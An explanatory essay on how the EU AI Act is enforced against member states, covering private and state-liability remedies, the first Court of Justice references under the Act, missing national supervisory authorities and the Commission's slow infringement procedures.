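A software firm might be able to sue a rival that sells a banned AI system, even in a country whose authority does nothing. The argument relies on an analogy with *Muñoz* (C-253/00, 2002), a dispute about grapes sold under the wrong variety names. The Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to sue a competitor for breaking an EU regulation on quality standards. The analogy is untested under the AI Act, whose safety rules differ from marketing standards for fruit.

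### Damages from the state

A person harmed by a state's breach of EU law can claim compensation from that state. The Court established this in *Francovich* (C-6/90, 1991), after Italy failed to set up the fund that a directive required for employees of insolvent companies. The claimant must show that the rule was meant to give individuals rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused the loss.

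The ban on live identification probably meets the first condition, because its purpose is to protect the people in front of the camera. Someone wrongly arrested after an illegal scan would have a plausible claim. Winning damages for a government's failure to set up an AI authority would be much harder. In *Paul* (C-222/02, 2004), depositors who had lost savings in a German bank blamed poor supervision, but the Court held that the EU's banking directives gave them no right to have the authorities supervise properly. The Court could well read the AI Act's rules on national authorities the same way.

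Compensation is slow. The Spanish fishing companies in *Factortame* went to court in 1988 and settled with the British government for about £55 million in 2000.

### The first cases that cite the Act

Three references that cite the AI Act have reached the Court of Justice, but none is likely to clarify much about how far a state may depart from it. Two of them, C-806/24 and C-245/25, concern Article 86, which lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. C-806/24 comes from a Sofia court and involves the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria.

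In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026), an AI standards specialist, argues that neither case can yet succeed on Article 86 and that both have other structural problems. Timing alone probably defeats the Article 86 claims, because the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The Court could decline to answer, or it could turn to data protection law. It ruled in February 2025 that this law lets people demand an explanation of some automated decisions (C-203/22).

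The third reference also comes from Bulgaria. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), the judges ask whether software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters is a high-risk system. They also ask whether EU cartel rules stop a court from relying on the software's report if the software was meant for a market outside the EU and the expert adapted it to EU standards.

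The high-risk question has the same timing problem. It may still be the most useful of the three, because a program that applies fixed physical formulas may not be AI, and the Act's definition of an AI system already applies. A ruling on that definition would affect every country. But nobody in these cases is challenging a national law that conflicts with the Act, so a judgment on Italy's rules for minors, for example, would need another dispute.

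### States that named no authority

A state can also break the Act by doing nothing. Each state had to name its supervisory authorities and set penalties by 2 August 2025. Days before the deadline, the Commission was still pressing governments to prepare, and it sent them a template for judging whether their authorities had adequate resources (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities*, 2025). Most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to Shadée Pinto's *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025).

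The Future of Life Institute counted again on 17 June 2026, ten and a half months after the deadline. Nine states had designated both kinds of authority that the Act requires, one to supervise the market and one to approve certifiers. Twelve had made some progress, with a draft law, an announcement or a single authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither. Germany's network regulator took up its role in July, nearly a year late (*Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung*, 2026).

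Even a formal designation does not prove that a state has complied. Hungary is one of the nine, but it made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority, and the Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial. States must also fund them adequately. The Commission has asked governments to report on money and staff, but a state could easily name an existing agency on time and give it no staff for the work.

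On its page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the Commission warns that it may open infringement proceedings against states without a market surveillance authority. It does not appear to have done so by late November 2026. Its July infringement packages include nothing on the AI Act, and the June package has no section on digital policy, though the packages describe only the main decisions.

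The Commission is generally slower to act when a state hasn't appointed an authority or set penalties than when it hasn't passed a national law to implement a directive. It sent letters to 23 states about the cybersecurity directive within six weeks of the deadline for passing those laws. The laws in the following cases are regulations, like the AI Act.

| Regulation | What was missing | Deadline | First letters | Delay |
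|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation fuel | Penalty rules in 13 states | 31 December 2024 | June 2026 | 17 months |
| Digital resilience of banks and insurers | Notice of penalty rules from 3 states | 17 January 2025 | July 2026 | Nearly 18 months |
| Deforestation | Some or all authorities in 4 states | 30 December 2023 | November 2026 | Nearly 35 months |

The aviation figures come from the European Commission (2026), and the deforestation figures from EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). If the Commission took as long to act under the AI Act, it would send the first letters between January 2027 and July 2028. Some countries could therefore enter the high-risk phase in December 2027 without a working authority and without having received even a formal warning.

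The gap already matters for the bans and transparency duties, which national authorities have had to help enforce since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, but a job applicant in a country without one has nowhere to complain. Another state's authority could still act against the software, but not against the employer.

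Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed businesses and civil society groups across Europe for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. They list a lack of contact points among the obstacles interviewees described, and "calculated non-compliance" among the ways companies might adapt.

### Does a slow remedy amount to permission?

A cynical government could conclude that it needs no lawful exemption, because it could pass a law that breaks the AI Act, use it for a full term of office and leave a successor to repeal it, without ever paying a fine. Hungary's record supports this view. In January 2026 the Court ruled against a Hungarian fee that fell mainly on foreign-owned building-material companies. According to the European Commission, the government then tried to keep the fee by moving it from one law to another.

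However, the threat of a case often changes national law early. Italy rewrote much of its AI bill after the Commission objected. In December 2025 Slovakia's parliament voted to abolish the country's whistleblower protection office. The Commission opened a case in January, and Slovakia repealed the change before it took effect. The Commission sent letters about the cybersecurity directive to 23 states but referred only four to the Court. These successes are easy to overlook because they produce no court judgment, and nobody can count the bills that ministries quietly dropped. But they come mostly from governments that had little at stake, so they are weak evidence of how a government determined to keep its law would respond.

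Hungary's reversal is weak evidence for either view. It followed both a ruling and an election that removed the government responsible for the law. The Commission had withheld some EU funds over the same law since 2022, but the old government kept the law anyway.

How quickly a state is stopped probably depends most on whom its unlawful rule hurts. If a state imposes extra duties on AI companies, those companies have the lawyers and the financial motive to ask a national judge to set the rule aside. The rule might not survive the first serious lawsuit, and even the risk of one makes it less useful to the government. If a state instead gives its police a power that the Act forbids, the people affected may never learn that a camera identified them, and no company has a reason to sue, so the illegal surveillance could last for years.
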